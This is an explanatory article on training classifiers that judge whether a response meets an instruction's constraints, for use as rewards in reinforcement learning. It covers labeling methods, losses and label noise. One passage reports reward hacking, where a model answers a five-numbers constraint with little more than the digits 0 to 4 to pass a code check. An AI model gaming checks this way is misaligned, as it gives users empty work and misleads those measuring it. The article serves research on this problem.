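# Learned constraint verifiers as reward models: training a classifier to judge whether a response satisfies an instruction's constraints

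## What is a learned constraint verifier, and why train one?

A learned constraint verifier is a model that takes a piece of text and one stated requirement and judges whether the text meets it. Developers train these verifiers mainly to automate feedback, using the judgments as the reward when they train another model to follow instructions. Users usually attach conditions to their requests, such as keeping a summary under 100 words or making an explanation simple enough for a ten-year-old, and a model that does the task well can still miss them.

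Take this instruction: write a poem about a curious cat, give it a title in double angular brackets, use no commas, and keep the tone melancholy. Suppose a model answers:

```
<<The Cat in the Empty House>>

She sniffs at each door in the hall.
The coats have gone from the hooks.
She looks for his chair by the wall
and no one is there when she looks.
```

Writing the cat poem is the task, and the other three items are constraints. A constraint is one checkable requirement that an instruction places on the response, apart from the task. A few lines of code can check two of them. A search for text between double angular brackets finds the title, and a search for commas finds none. Melancholy is harder to check this way. A program that looked for words like "sad" or "tears" would reject this poem, which contains neither, and would accept a cheerful one about a cat that never sheds tears.

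Researchers call a constraint hard if a short program can check it, as with a word limit or a required keyword, and soft if checking it requires understanding meaning, as with tone or intended audience. "Hard" does not mean difficult to satisfy, though models do fail hard constraints. *Instructions are all you need* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cat poem that needed a bracketed title, fewer than 13 sentences and no commas. The model mentioned all three requirements in its written reasoning, but its poem had no title, 15 sentences and many commas.

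Whether a constraint counts as hard or soft depends partly on how much code someone is willing to write. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) treats only length, format and keyword requirements as hard and uses a language model to judge the rest. Other researchers have written programs to check more unusual requirements, such as naming a minimum number of different people.

A constraint verifier is anything that takes a response and a constraint and returns whether the response satisfies the constraint, as the comma search does. A learned verifier is trained to do this from examples. For the poem above, it would take the poem and the words "keep the tone melancholy" and return a yes or no, or a probability of yes, such as 0.9. If there are three constraints, it gives a separate verdict for each. The classifier of Ren and colleagues receives only the response and the constraint, while the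 verifier in *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) also receives the original request. Both kinds can make two types of error. A false pass is a verdict of "satisfied" on a response that violates the constraint, and a false fail is the reverse.

### Verdicts as rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes responses to a prompt. Each response is scored, and the policy is updated to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from a check on the response, such as comparing a final number with the known answer to a math problem or running unit tests on code. Constraints suit RLVR because checking them requires no reference answer. If a prompt asks for a melancholy poem about a cat, nobody has to write an ideal poem, as long as there is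 some way to tell whether a given poem meets the constraints.

Much recent work on constraints uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, and the algorithm compares each response's reward with the group's average. Suppose four cat poems satisfy three, two, two and one of the constraints, and the reward is the fraction satisfied. The average poem satisfies two, so training pushes the policy toward the first poem and away from the last, while the middle two have little effect. If all four poems earn the same reward, the comparison gives training no direction. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO doesn't need that model. In *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2025) chose GRPO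 for its simplicity and to fit their computing budget.

This kind of training requires a very large number of verdicts. Peng and colleagues train on about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each, and sample 16 responses per instruction. One pass produces about 350,000 responses and 2.2 million response–constraint pairs to judge. People cannot label pairs that quickly while training runs, so software has to do it.

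### The alternatives to training one

Code is the obvious first choice because it is fast, takes little compute and gives the same answer every time. But it can be wrong even on hard constraints. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, describe an email that had to end with a set postscript. A model that puts the postscript in bold has arguably complied, but the formatting marks break a simple text match and produce a false fail. They added a second, looser check that strips out formatting and also tries dropping the first or last line. This can produce false passes, because an answer over its word limit may meet the limit once a line is removed.

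Those are repairable problems. The lack of coverage is not, or at least not with more code. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, who work only with code-checked constraints, concede that many of the constraints people actually use have no easily verifiable ground truth. Peng and colleagues put numbers on the gap with a test in which a method must pick the better of two responses. When the worse response broke only hard constraints, automatically generated code picked correctly 60.6% of the time. When it broke only soft ones, the figure was 13.2%. (Ties presumably count as failures, which would explain a score below the 50% of a coin flip.)

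Checking only the constraint also fails to measure whether the response does the task. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, when told to include exactly five numbers, replied with little more than the digits 0 to 4. The reply passed the code check, but language models grading how well it answered the request gave it 2.00 out of 10, against 9.33 for the same model's reply without the constraint. Training a verifier does not fix this by itself, because a verifier that receives only the response and the constraint cannot check the response against the request.

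The next option is a prompted judge, a general language model asked in a prompt whether the response satisfies the constraint, with no training for that task. It can assess tone and audience. In the same test from Peng and colleagues, the reasoning model QwQ-32B picked correctly on 48.1% of the soft-constraint pairs and 31.5% of the hard ones, where code did better. It was especially weak on keyword and length constraints, which Peng and colleagues suggest may be because language models have trouble counting. Using code for hard constraints and QwQ-32B for soft ones beat either method alone, and this split has since become common. QwQ-32B is a 2025 model, and newer judges should be more accurate.

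The more lasting objection is that judging takes a lot of computation, because a reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before each verdict. Ren and colleagues timed QwQ-32B at 25.3 seconds on test instructions with four constraints, and their own trained classifier at 0.2 seconds, though QwQ-32B's rankings agreed better with human rankings. Peng and colleagues reduce the number of verdicts by putting all of an instruction's soft constraints to the judge in a single call. But a single verdict loses information. Dash and colleagues give the example of a prompt that requires three bullet points and a mention of Paris, and bans the word "travel". A response that meets two of these requirements fails under an all-or-nothing verdict, and the result doesn't show which one it missed.

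A preference reward model, the standard tool for training chatbots on human feedback, returns one number for how good a response is overall. It trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected, and learns to score the chosen response higher. Its score combines everything that made one response preferable to another, including accuracy, style and perhaps compliance with the constraints. A high score for the cat poem would not show whether it contains a comma, and the model's input has no place to specify which constraint to check.

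In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested how much these models learn about constraints anyway. One part of the benchmark presents a prompt with a constraint, such as "Answer without the letter u", and four responses, exactly one of which complies. Guessing would score 25%. The top-ranked reward model chose the compliant response 66.3% of the time, but scored 96.7% on the benchmark's safety section and 98.4% on telling on-topic answers from off-topic ones. The other preference-style reward models among the leaders scored between 35.0% and 50.6% on the constraint section. The rewards these models assign therefore carry some information about constraints, but far too little to rely on. The test used constraints that code can check, so it doesn't show how well the same models would judge tone.

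A trained verifier is meant to combine the strengths of these options by judging one named constraint at a time, including soft constraints, with little enough compute to run millions of times. The two most common designs are a binary classifier, which outputs only the probability that the constraint is satisfied, and a generative verifier, which takes longer because it writes an explanation before its verdict. Both need labeled training examples and make mistakes that the policy may learn to exploit.

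### History

Trained models that judge one stated rule at a time predate most of this vocabulary. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot for answering factual questions. Its developers wrote 23 short rules, including "Do not offer financial advice". Paid raters each received a rule, tried to get the chatbot to break it, and recorded whether it did. DeepMind used these ratings to train a "rule reward model", a 70-billion-parameter language model that learned to answer Yes or No. Given a dialogue and the text of a rule, it estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken the rule at any point. A separate preference reward model scored general quality, and reinforcement learning used the sum of the two rewards.

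Glaese and colleagues also tested whether naming the rule helped. They trained one classifier to judge specific rules and another, on the same data, to judge only whether a dialogue was unsafe in general. At detecting whether a dialogue broke any rule, the rule-by-rule classifier reached an AUC of 0.85 and the general one 0.77. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random violating dialogue above a random compliant one.) With half the training data, the gap widened to 0.81 against 0.69. The experiment used only 538 dialogues, so the exact sizes of the gaps deserve little weight, but the human raters showed a similar pattern. Their agreement was 0.53 when asked about specific harms and 0.37 when asked about harm in general, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is probably the best early evidence for judging requirements one at a time.

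Sparrow's rule model had a much narrower task than a constraint verifier, because its developers fixed the rules in advance and applied them to every conversation. A constraint verifier has to judge whether a response meets any requirement a user types, including kinds that never appeared in its training data.

The next influential step replaced learned judgment with code. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues, most of them at Google, observed that the standard for an instruction like "write with a funny tone" is unclear, so they built IFEval, a benchmark that uses only instructions code can check. It has 541 prompts and 25 types of instruction, including the bracketed title and the ban on commas from the cat poem. GPT-4 satisfied every instruction in 76.89% of the prompts under the strict check. IFEval became the standard test of instruction following. Pyatkin and colleagues reported that by mid-2025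 many leading models scored above 80% on it, some with as few as 2 billion parameters, and responded with IFBench, a set of 58 new code-checked constraints on which GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. According to Yoon and colleagues, as of October 2026 the evaluation platform Artificial Analysis measured instruction following by IFBench's constraint checks alone.

*Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, used these checks as a reward as well as a test. It introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a method that replaces the reward model with a verification function. A response received a fixed reward if the function found it correct, and nothing otherwise. Of the roughly 30,000 training prompts, half were math problems and half carried constraints with matching code checks. Training with PPO raised the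 8-billion-parameter model's IFEval score only slightly, from 81.1 to 82.4. Using the same idea with GRPO and a wider range of constraints, Pyatkin and colleagues later raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 81.1 to 92.2.

All of this work covered only hard constraints. Soft constraints were first included in the reward in June 2025, when two groups published similar methods. Qin and colleagues used Python to check keywords, counts and formats, and had a model return True or False for constraints such as tone and theme, instead of the numerical score used in earlier work. Peng and colleagues combined code checks with verdicts from QwQ-32B, then trained a smaller generative verifier on those verdicts to replace it. Ren and colleagues did not use a large judge, and trained their classifier on labels inferred from how each response was produced.

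In May 2026 Dash and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Cohere, ran a cleaner test. They trained policies on IFEval-style constraints with a learned verifier's judgments as the only reward, and used code checks only to measure the outcome. IFEval scores rose by up to 11.1 points. The constraints had to be checkable by code to provide ground truth, so the result is stronger evidence that learned verifiers work for word limits and keywords than for qualities like a melancholy tone.

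## How are response–constraint pairs built and labelled?

Training a verifier takes thousands of examples, each consisting of a response, one constraint and a label for whether the response satisfies it. Sparrow's developers paid people to label the examples, and other groups get labels from experts or stronger language models. To avoid relying on people or stronger models, Ren and colleagues infer each label from the instruction the model was answering. The response counts as satisfying the constraint if the instruction included it, and as violating it if the constraint had not yet been added. Researchers call these pseudo-labels because nobody has read the responses to check them.

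### Adding one constraint at a time

The method starts with 3,000 seed instructions from public datasets. For each seed, GPT-4o is prompted to propose five constraints that would make the request harder, without rewriting the request. The prompt suggests 25 types of constraint, from word counts to the style of a particular author, but GPT-4o can invent others. For example, one seed instruction is to identify the main emotion in a sentence about a woman crying happy tears as she accepts an award. The added constraints include using the word "exuberant", writing in the style of a psychological evaluation report, addressing high school psychology students, and staying within 25 words.

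Ren and colleagues then make several versions of each instruction. The first includes only the first constraint, the second includes the first two, and so on up to five. The policy generates a response to each version and to the seed instruction, which has no constraints.

One of their examples asks for strategies to improve a project portfolio. It adds four constraints: include a case study of a successful product launch, use exactly three sentences, adopt a persuasive tone, and put the whole response in double quotes. The policy writes five responses, which receive these labels (1 for satisfied, 0 for violated):

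| Instruction the policy answered | Case study | Three sentences | Persuasive tone | Double quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| + case study | **1** | **0** | 0 | 0 |
| + three sentences | 1 | **1** | **0** | 0 |
| + persuasive tone | 1 | 1 | **1** | **0** |
| + double quotes | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** |

The training formula uses only the labels in bold. For each constraint, the positive example is the first response written with that constraint in the instruction, and the negative example is the last response written before it was added. The two instructions are otherwise identical, so the responses should differ mainly in whether they satisfy that constraint. Using only these labels also avoids the risky assumption, behind the rest of the table, that a model keeps satisfying old constraints as new ones are added. Code can count sentences and find quotation marks,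 so the classifier needs only the case study and tone columns.

The size of the training set, 14,058 examples, fits this reading. The five-constraint instructions that Ren and colleagues used contain 8,101 soft constraints, so two labels for each would make 16,202 examples, while labeling all six responses against every soft constraint would make 48,606.

In one published pair from the training data, the task concerns a story in which Kathy spreads rumors about Sue, and the added constraint calls for a time limit on the role-play or on certain actions in it. The response written before the constraint was added is labelled 0. It names the two characters and describes their conflict, ending with Sue never talking to Kathy again, but contains no dates or deadlines. The response written afterward is labelled 1. It describes the same conflict and adds a schedule in which the rumors start on Monday,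 Sue finds out by Wednesday, they argue on Thursday, and they are no longer speaking by the end of the week.

Both labels are defensible, although a schedule of events is arguably not a time limit. The positive response is also longer, at about 100 words compared with about 40, and it uses the phrase "time constraint" twice. A classifier could separate the two by learning what a schedule looks like, or by using the length or the repeated phrase. One pair can't show how common such shortcuts are in the other 14,000 examples, but longer responses that name the constraint are a natural result of asking a model for one more thing each time.

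Ren and colleagues call their approach self-supervised and label-free. These terms fit the responses, which the policy writes, and the labels, which follow from the rule, but not the instructions, because GPT-4o supplied the constraints. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that GPT-4o's contribution matters little. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on answers that a larger model wrote for the generated data, its IFEval score rose by only 0.6 points. This is reasonable evidence that the instructions alone do not produce the full method's gains, but GPT-4o still determines which constraints the classifier learns from.

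### Two ways for a label to be wrong

The labeling rule works only if the policy violates a constraint before seeing it and satisfies it afterward. There are three other possibilities:

| Response before the constraint | Response after the constraint | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Violates it | Satisfies it | Both correct |
| Satisfies it | Satisfies it | The negative is wrong |
| Violates it | Violates it | The positive is wrong |
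| Satisfies it | Violates it | Both wrong |

The negative label is wrong when the response already met the constraint. The 25 suggested types include constraints that rule something out, such as "No responses about political topics," which a soup recipe satisfies without any prompting. An earlier constraint can also lead a response to satisfy a later one. If an instruction already asks for an explanation suited to a six-year-old, adding "use simple words" will probably change very little, and the response written before the addition gets an incorrect 0.

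Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) screened for this problem when they built *SEQUOR*, a benchmark that tests whether models keep following constraints over long conversations. They extracted constraints from real chats, had small models answer 100 tasks without any constraint, and asked three prompted judges whether the answers satisfied each constraint. They kept a constraint only if every judge found that at least 70% of the answers violated it. They give "Answer in proper English" as an example of a constraint that models usually follow by default. A constraint that passes this filter may still be satisfied by default in up to 30% of answers. Ren and colleagues describe no such filter, so their rate of wrong negatives could be higher, at least for the blander constraints.

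The positive label is wrong when the model saw the constraint but failed to meet it, which is the failure that users complain about and the reason for training on constraints. In *Step-by-Step Mastery*, an earlier project with the same first author as the pseudo-labeling method, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2025) also added constraints one at a time, but they checked the responses. They pointed out that even GPT-4 satisfied only 74.4% of constraints on FollowBench, a test with up to five constraints per instruction, and warned that a model may overlook old constraints as new ones are added. After each addition, they asked GPT-4o to compare the new response with the best earlier one and kept whichever followed the longer instruction better. The pseudo-labeling method omits this step because it avoids outside supervision such as a GPT-4o judge.

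The number of positives this affects is hard to estimate, but Ren and colleagues provide a rough guide by reporting how often two of their policies satisfied constraints before training. Across three benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct satisfied 75% to 81% of the constraints, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model of the same size, satisfied 64% to 73%. If the training constraints were equally hard for these models, about a fifth to a third of the positive labels would be wrong. The true share may be well below that, because people who write benchmarks look for instructions that models fail to follow.

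Some combinations of constraints are also impossible to satisfy. The list of suggested types includes a "contradictory constraint", illustrated by a request for a five-character quotation and 1,000 words. Ren and colleagues say they avoid obvious conflicts by defining the types in advance and letting GPT-4o choose among them, but neither measure tests whether any response can satisfy the finished combination. Canaverde and colleagues tested this for their sets of three constraints, keeping a set only if, on at least 70% of tasks, all three judges agreed that one of the sampled responses met every constraint.

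*Beyond the Trade-off* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the method, assumes that the later response is likely to satisfy the new constraint and that the earlier one does not. The main text of the revised version claims only that the later response shows "stronger adherence" than the earlier one, though an appendix keeps the assumption that the later response is likely to satisfy the constraint. The weaker claim is easier to believe, but it does not justify labelling the earlier response 0 and the later one 1. If the earlier response is somewhat melancholy and the later one is more so, the later one adheres more strongly, but both may satisfy a constraint requiring a melancholy tone.

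### The human check

To test their labels, Ren and colleagues sampled 50 groups from the classifier's training data. Each group contained an instruction with five constraints and five responses, one for each version of the instruction as constraints were added. Three computer science students ranked each group's responses by how many of the five constraints they satisfied, and a majority vote settled disagreements. If adding constraints works as intended, the response to the full instruction should rank highest and the response to the one-constraint version lowest.

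The human rankings almost always matched this order. Kendall's tau was 94.0, and a second measure, position consistency, was 97.0, both on a scale that tops out at 100. Kendall's tau works by comparing items two at a time. Five responses make ten pairs, and for each pair the human ranking either agrees with the expected order or reverses it. With no ties,

tau = (agreeing pairs − reversed pairs) / all pairs.

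A tau of 0.94 therefore means that 97% of pairs agree and 3% are reversed. Ren and colleagues describe position consistency only as the consistency of relative positions, but the score of 97.0 matches the share of agreeing pairs, so the two numbers probably measure nearly the same thing.

The error rate could be higher than the 3% average among neighboring responses, which are the pairs the classifier trains on. Neighbors differ by one constraint and make up only four of the ten pairs in a group. The other six pairs are easier to order because their instructions differ by two to four constraints. Fifty groups contain 500 pairs, so 3% is 15 reversed pairs. In the worst case, all 15 would be among the 200 neighboring pairs, an error rate of 7.5%, which would still be a good result for a ranking.

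The more serious limitation is that a correct ranking can hide wrong labels. In the portfolio example, the response might already have been persuasive before the tone constraint was added, as advice about strategy often is. If the next response is persuasive too, both satisfy the same number of constraints, and the first response's negative label for tone is wrong. The students could not record a tie and were told to favor whichever response met the constraints "more clearly and completely", which will usually be the one written to meet the tone constraint. Their ranking then matches the expected order, and the wrong label goes undetected.

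A failed attempt can go undetected in the same way. If the later response tries to be persuasive and falls short, it may still be more persuasive than the earlier one, so the students rank it higher. Its label remains 1 even though it violates the constraint. The check is therefore good evidence for the weaker claim that adding a constraint makes a response follow it more closely, but weak evidence that individual labels are correct. Ren and colleagues claim more than this when they write that their pseudo-labels agree with human judgments in over 90% of cases, because those cases are comparisons between responses.

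The groups also didn't include the response to the bare seed. All five responses came from instructions that included the first constraint, so the check can't show whether adding that constraint made a difference. A fifth of the labels are therefore untested, even as rankings.

A more direct test would ask people whether a single response satisfies a single constraint. Ren and colleagues did label their training data by hand, to train a second classifier for comparison. They report that classifier's accuracy but not how often the human labels and the pseudo-labels disagreed, which would settle the question.

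### Working backward from a response

Another way to avoid unmet constraints is to derive them from an existing response. In *Constraint Back-translation Improves Complex Instruction Following of Large Language Models*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2024) start with pairs of instructions and good responses. They use a model to identify constraints that each response already satisfies, then add them to the instruction. For example, the response to a request for a blog post on French cuisine might be chatty, 420 words long and divided into five sections. Each of these properties can become a constraint that the response already meets. Describing a text in this way is easier for the model than writing one that satisfies several constraints at once.

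Qi and colleagues used Llama3-70B-Instruct to generate most of the constraints. They used Python scripts for the other six types, including length, because language models handle length poorly. For the 420-word blog post, a script would count the words and pick a range that contains 420. The model then checked each constraint it had generated against the response and discarded any that the response didn't meet. This check is not fully independent, because the model may repeat its own misreadings. Qi and colleagues also reviewed 50 samples by hand and reported "minimal noise", but gave no rate.

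Peng and colleagues used back-translation to build VerInstruct, the training set they use with a verifier that combines code and a prompted judge. They sampled 25,000 instruction–response pairs from four public datasets and had a Llama model look in each response for ten types of constraint, such as writing style, paragraph structure and a required opening or closing sentence. The model was told to leave a type blank if the response contained no constraint of that type. They used scripts to add length limits, then removed instructions with fewer than two constraints and trained on the roughly 22,000 that remained.

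VerInstruct pairs each constraint with a way of checking it, rather than storing a verdict for every new response. Hard constraints come with a short Python program, written by another language model and reviewed by hand. Soft constraints carry a tag that sends them to the prompted judge during training. The original response is used only to supply the constraints, and the policy writes new responses for the judge and the code to assess.

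Unlike asking GPT-4o to invent constraints, back-translation ensures that the constraints don't contradict each other, provided the model describes the original response correctly, because that response satisfies them all. But back-translation produces only positive examples. A classifier that always answered "satisfied" would score perfectly on them, so training a verifier also requires violations from another source.

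The constraints may also be too easy. If a constraint describes an ordinary response, such as "use a clear and informative tone", most other responses will satisfy it too. *SEQUOR*'s screening would probably remove many of these. Back-translation works only if ordinary responses meet many constraints that nobody stated, which is also a reason to worry about the negative labels in the incremental method. The two methods differ, since back-translation picks constraints to fit the response, while GPT-4o proposes them without seeing one. But with five constraints per instruction, it seems inevitable that some responses will meet a constraint by accident.

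### Asking a model to break the constraint

Negative examples can also come from a model that violates the constraint on purpose. Canaverde and colleagues did this to choose the prompted judge for *SEQUOR*. They paired 500 constraints with 500 tasks and had Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2 each write two answers to every pair, one that satisfied the constraint and one that violated it. They checked by hand that a subset of the answers matched their intended labels, and used those labels as the ground truth for the full set.

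They then asked four judges whether each answer satisfied its constraint. The figures below are averages over the two sets:

| Judge | Correct on obeying answers | Correct on violating answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (instruct) | 84.9% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 87.9% | 98.4% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 88.3% | 98.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 91.1% | 98.6% |

All four judges caught nearly every violation but rejected roughly one in ten answers that were supposed to comply. The judges may be too strict, but some of those answers may also be mislabelled, because a model told to follow a constraint can still fail. The violation labels are more reliable, since a model told to break a constraint is unlikely to satisfy it by accident. Mislabelling can't explain every rejection, because the judges were given the same answers and their scores differ by up to six points.

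The high scores on violations should also be discounted somewhat. Before the test, Canaverde and colleagues removed subjective constraints, such as "Write a creative response", by keeping only those on which GPT-oss-120B, GLM-4.7 and the instruct version of Qwen3-235B agreed in at least 70% of tasks. These three judges are also among the four in the table. The pool also excludes constraints on content, like the case study in the portfolio example.

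Deliberate violations may be easier to spot than natural ones. A model instructed to violate "keep the tone melancholy" can write something exuberant, while a failed attempt to follow it is more likely to be a sad poem with a cheerful last line. *MCJudgeBench* (2026), a benchmark for judges that uses natural responses, has a "partial" label for constraints that a response satisfies incompletely, a category that pseudo-labels and deliberate violations lack.

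*IF-RewardBench* (2026) gives some idea of how hard natural violations are to identify. It uses ordinary model responses to 842 instructions, and its annotators marked 74.6% of the constraints as followed. The benchmark also reports human performance as F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the judge catches most cases of a given kind and raises few false alarms. People scored 0.923 at identifying followed constraints and 0.744 at identifying violated ones, whereas in *SEQUOR* violations were easier to identify.

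Some of this difference arises because violations are only a quarter of the cases in *IF-RewardBench*, so even a modest rate of false alarms among the other three quarters lowers the score. If GPT-oss-120B judged 1,000 constraints in that mix with the same error rates as in *SEQUOR*, it would catch 251 of the 254 violations and wrongly flag 86 of the 746 followed constraints, for an F1 of about 0.85 on violations. That is well below 98.8% but still well above the human 0.744. The remaining gap suggests that natural violations are harder to identify, though this is a loose comparison between models and people on benchmarks with different constraints.

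In the incremental method's pseudo-labeled data, every negative is a response to an instruction that did not contain the constraint. The data also includes responses that tried to meet the constraint and failed, but the labeling rule marks all of them as satisfied. For example, if an instruction asks for a melancholy poem and the response is only quiet, the pair would be labeled positive. The classifier therefore never trains on a correctly labeled failed attempt. During reinforcement learning, however, the policy always sees the constraints, so most of the violations the classifier has to catch are failed attempts.

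## How is the binary classifier trained, and what does its output mean?

The classifier begins as an ordinary chat model. Ren and colleagues made three classifiers, from the 1.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Instead of scoring every token in its vocabulary to choose the next one, as a chat model does, the classifier gives only two scores, one for "violated" and one for "satisfied", and generates no text.

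The classifier's input is a prompt containing one constraint and one response. In the published training examples, the constraint follows the word "Question" and the response follows the word "Answer". For the cat poem, the classifier would receive "keep the tone melancholy" and then the poem. An instruction with three soft constraints requires three inputs, each containing the same response.

Ren and colleagues use full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of the model's weights instead of a small added set. They train for three epochs (passes over the data) on 14,058 examples, with a batch size of 1 and a learning rate of 5e-6. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. This is little training for a 7-billion-parameter model. It is presumably enough because the chat model can already recognize a persuasive tone or a case study, and fine-tuning mainly has to teach it to express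 that judgment as two scores.

The 1.5B classifier scores the 1.5B policies, and the Llama classifier scores the Llama policy. The 7B Qwen classifier scores all the other Qwen-based policies, including a 32B one, so a verifier can be much smaller than the model whose responses it scores.

### From two scores to a probability

The two scores are called logits, and they can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax converts them into a probability. With z0 as the logit for "violated" and z1 as the logit for "satisfied",

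P(satisfied) = exp(z1) / (exp(z0) + exp(z1)).

Suppose the cat poem gets logits of −0.5 for "violated" and 1.7 for "satisfied". Then exp(−0.5) is 0.61 and exp(1.7) is 5.47, so the probability of "satisfied" is 5.47 / 6.08, or 0.90. Only the gap between the logits matters, so logits of 9.5 and 11.7 would also give 0.90. Equal logits give 0.5, which makes 0.5 the natural cutoff between the two verdicts.

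Training adjusts the weights to reduce a quantity called binary cross-entropy. Write f(o, c) for the probability that the classifier assigns to response o satisfying constraint c. For the kth constraint, o_k is the positive example and o_(k−1) is the negative one. The loss adds two terms for every constraint:

L = −Σ [ log f(o_k, c_k) + log(1 − f(o_(k−1), c_k)) ].

The first term penalizes a low probability on the positive example, and the second penalizes a high probability on the negative one. On a positive example, the loss is 0.11 for an output of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5, and 2.30 for 0.1, so it penalizes a confident mistake much more than an unsure output.

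Although the examples come in pairs, this loss evaluates each response separately against its own label. The classifier has to place each response on the correct side of a fixed threshold.

### Training on comparisons instead

Preference reward models usually train on comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. With r_a as the score of the preferred response, a, and r_b as the score of the other, b, the form that Ren and colleagues use is

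L = −log σ(r_a − r_b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 5 and 3 therefore imply an 88% chance that a is the better response, and so do scores of −14.5 and −16.5. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states more generally that where a Bradley–Terry score exists, it is unique only up to an additive constant.

No particular score from a Bradley–Terry model marks the point where a constraint becomes satisfied. The model can rank two poems by how melancholy they are, but its scores don't show whether either is melancholy enough. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that getting a probability from such a model requires a separate calibration step.

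A reward may not need a threshold. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, since the aim is to find the better ones. This seems right for a single constraint. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so an unknown constant added to all their scores would cancel out.

When an instruction has several constraints, knowing which response is better on each one may not be enough to pick the overall winner. If one response has the better tone and another suits the audience better, the winner depends on the size of each gap. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed range, so one constraint could dominate the total just because its scores are more spread out. A classifier's output runs from 0 to 1 for every constraint, so it can be averaged with the 0 or 1 from a code check.

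The Bradley–Terry loss has one advantage for pseudo-labeled data. It requires only that the later response follow the constraint more closely than the earlier one, which is what the human ranking check found. The classifier needs each label to be correct, so one might expect the Bradley–Terry model to do better.

The Bradley–Terry model agreed less with human rankings than the classifier did. Ren and colleagues trained a 7B model with each loss and tested both on 50 groups of responses with four constraints and 50 with five. With four constraints, Kendall's tau was 62.7 for the classifier and 59.3 for the Bradley–Terry model. With five, it was 61.2 and 48.8. Both models took less than half a second per group. The classifier's result is more impressive because the Bradley–Terry loss is designed for ranking. However, Ren and colleagues don't explain how they paired the responses for the Bradley–Terry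 model or whether it scored constraints one at a time, and either choice could account for some of the gap.

A larger comparison had mixed results. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter model to judge, Yes or No, whether a response fulfills a stated principle, such as "clarity" or "accuracy of information". They compared it with a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same prompts and responses. On two tests of picking the better response, the yes/no model scored 76.3 to the Bradley–Terry model's 68.9 (JudgeBench) and 83.6 to its 78.5 (RM-Bench).

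But Wang and colleagues also gave the yes/no model extra information: a principle suited to each part of the test. When they gave it "accuracy of information" every time, its JudgeBench score fell to 70.9, only two points above the Bradley–Terry model. Its RM-Bench score held up better, at 81.9. The part of a third test closest to constraint checking covers missed requirements in the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model scored slightly higher on it, 90.7 to 90.0. These results seem to support naming the criterion more than they support the yes/no loss itself.

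### What wrong labels do to the output

The classifier's fixed cutoff comes from its labels, some of which are wrong. Ren and colleagues say their framework is designed to tolerate a small amount of noise, but they don't work out how the noise affects the output. The derivation below follows from the loss and a few assumptions, and is not a result from their paper.

Suppose that a share d of the negatives actually satisfy the constraint, and a share g of the positives actually violate it. Take 1,000 examples of each, with d = 0.3 and g = 0.1:

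| What the response does | Labeled 1 | Labeled 0 | Share labeled 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfies the constraint | 900 | 300 | 0.75 |
| Violates the constraint | 100 | 700 | 0.125 |

Now suppose that the classifier can tell perfectly whether a response satisfies the constraint, but has no way to tell which labels are wrong. It must then give the same output, f, to all 1,200 satisfying responses. Their total loss is

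−[ 900 log f + 300 log(1 − f) ],

which is lowest when 900 / f = 300 / (1 − f), or f = 0.75. The best output is simply the share of those responses labeled 1. In general, the best-fitting outputs are

- (1 − g) / (1 − g + d) for a satisfying response, and
- g / (g + 1 − d) for a violating response.

With correct labels, the classifier would output 1 for a poem that is clearly melancholy and 0 for one that clearly isn't. Here it outputs 0.75 and 0.125 instead.

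The order stays the same because the first expression is larger than the second whenever (1 − g)(1 − d) is larger than gd, which simplifies to d + g < 1. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) prove more generally, in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, that under the same condition the probability learned from noisy labels always rises with the true one. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the learned probability for clear cases also stays on the correct side of 0.5.

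Unclear cases may not. Suppose that a poem is borderline, and that a fraction p of the training responses that look like it satisfy the constraint. Its best-fitting output is a weighted average of the two values above:

0.75p + 0.125(1 − p) = 0.125 + 0.625p.

When the true probability of compliance, p, is 0.5, the classifier outputs 0.44. It outputs 0.5 when p is 0.6, so a cutoff of 0.5 would reject some responses that probably comply. With d and g, one could solve the formula for p, but Ren and colleagues report neither rate.

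This may help explain why training on hand-made labels improved their classifier's test accuracy by less than a percentage point. Accuracy depends only on which side of the cutoff an output falls, and most clear cases stay on the correct side. A reward that uses the probability itself is affected more. In this example, fixing a violated soft constraint raises the classifier's output by 0.625, while fixing a hard constraint raises the code check's output by 1, so the soft constraint counts for less when the two are averaged.

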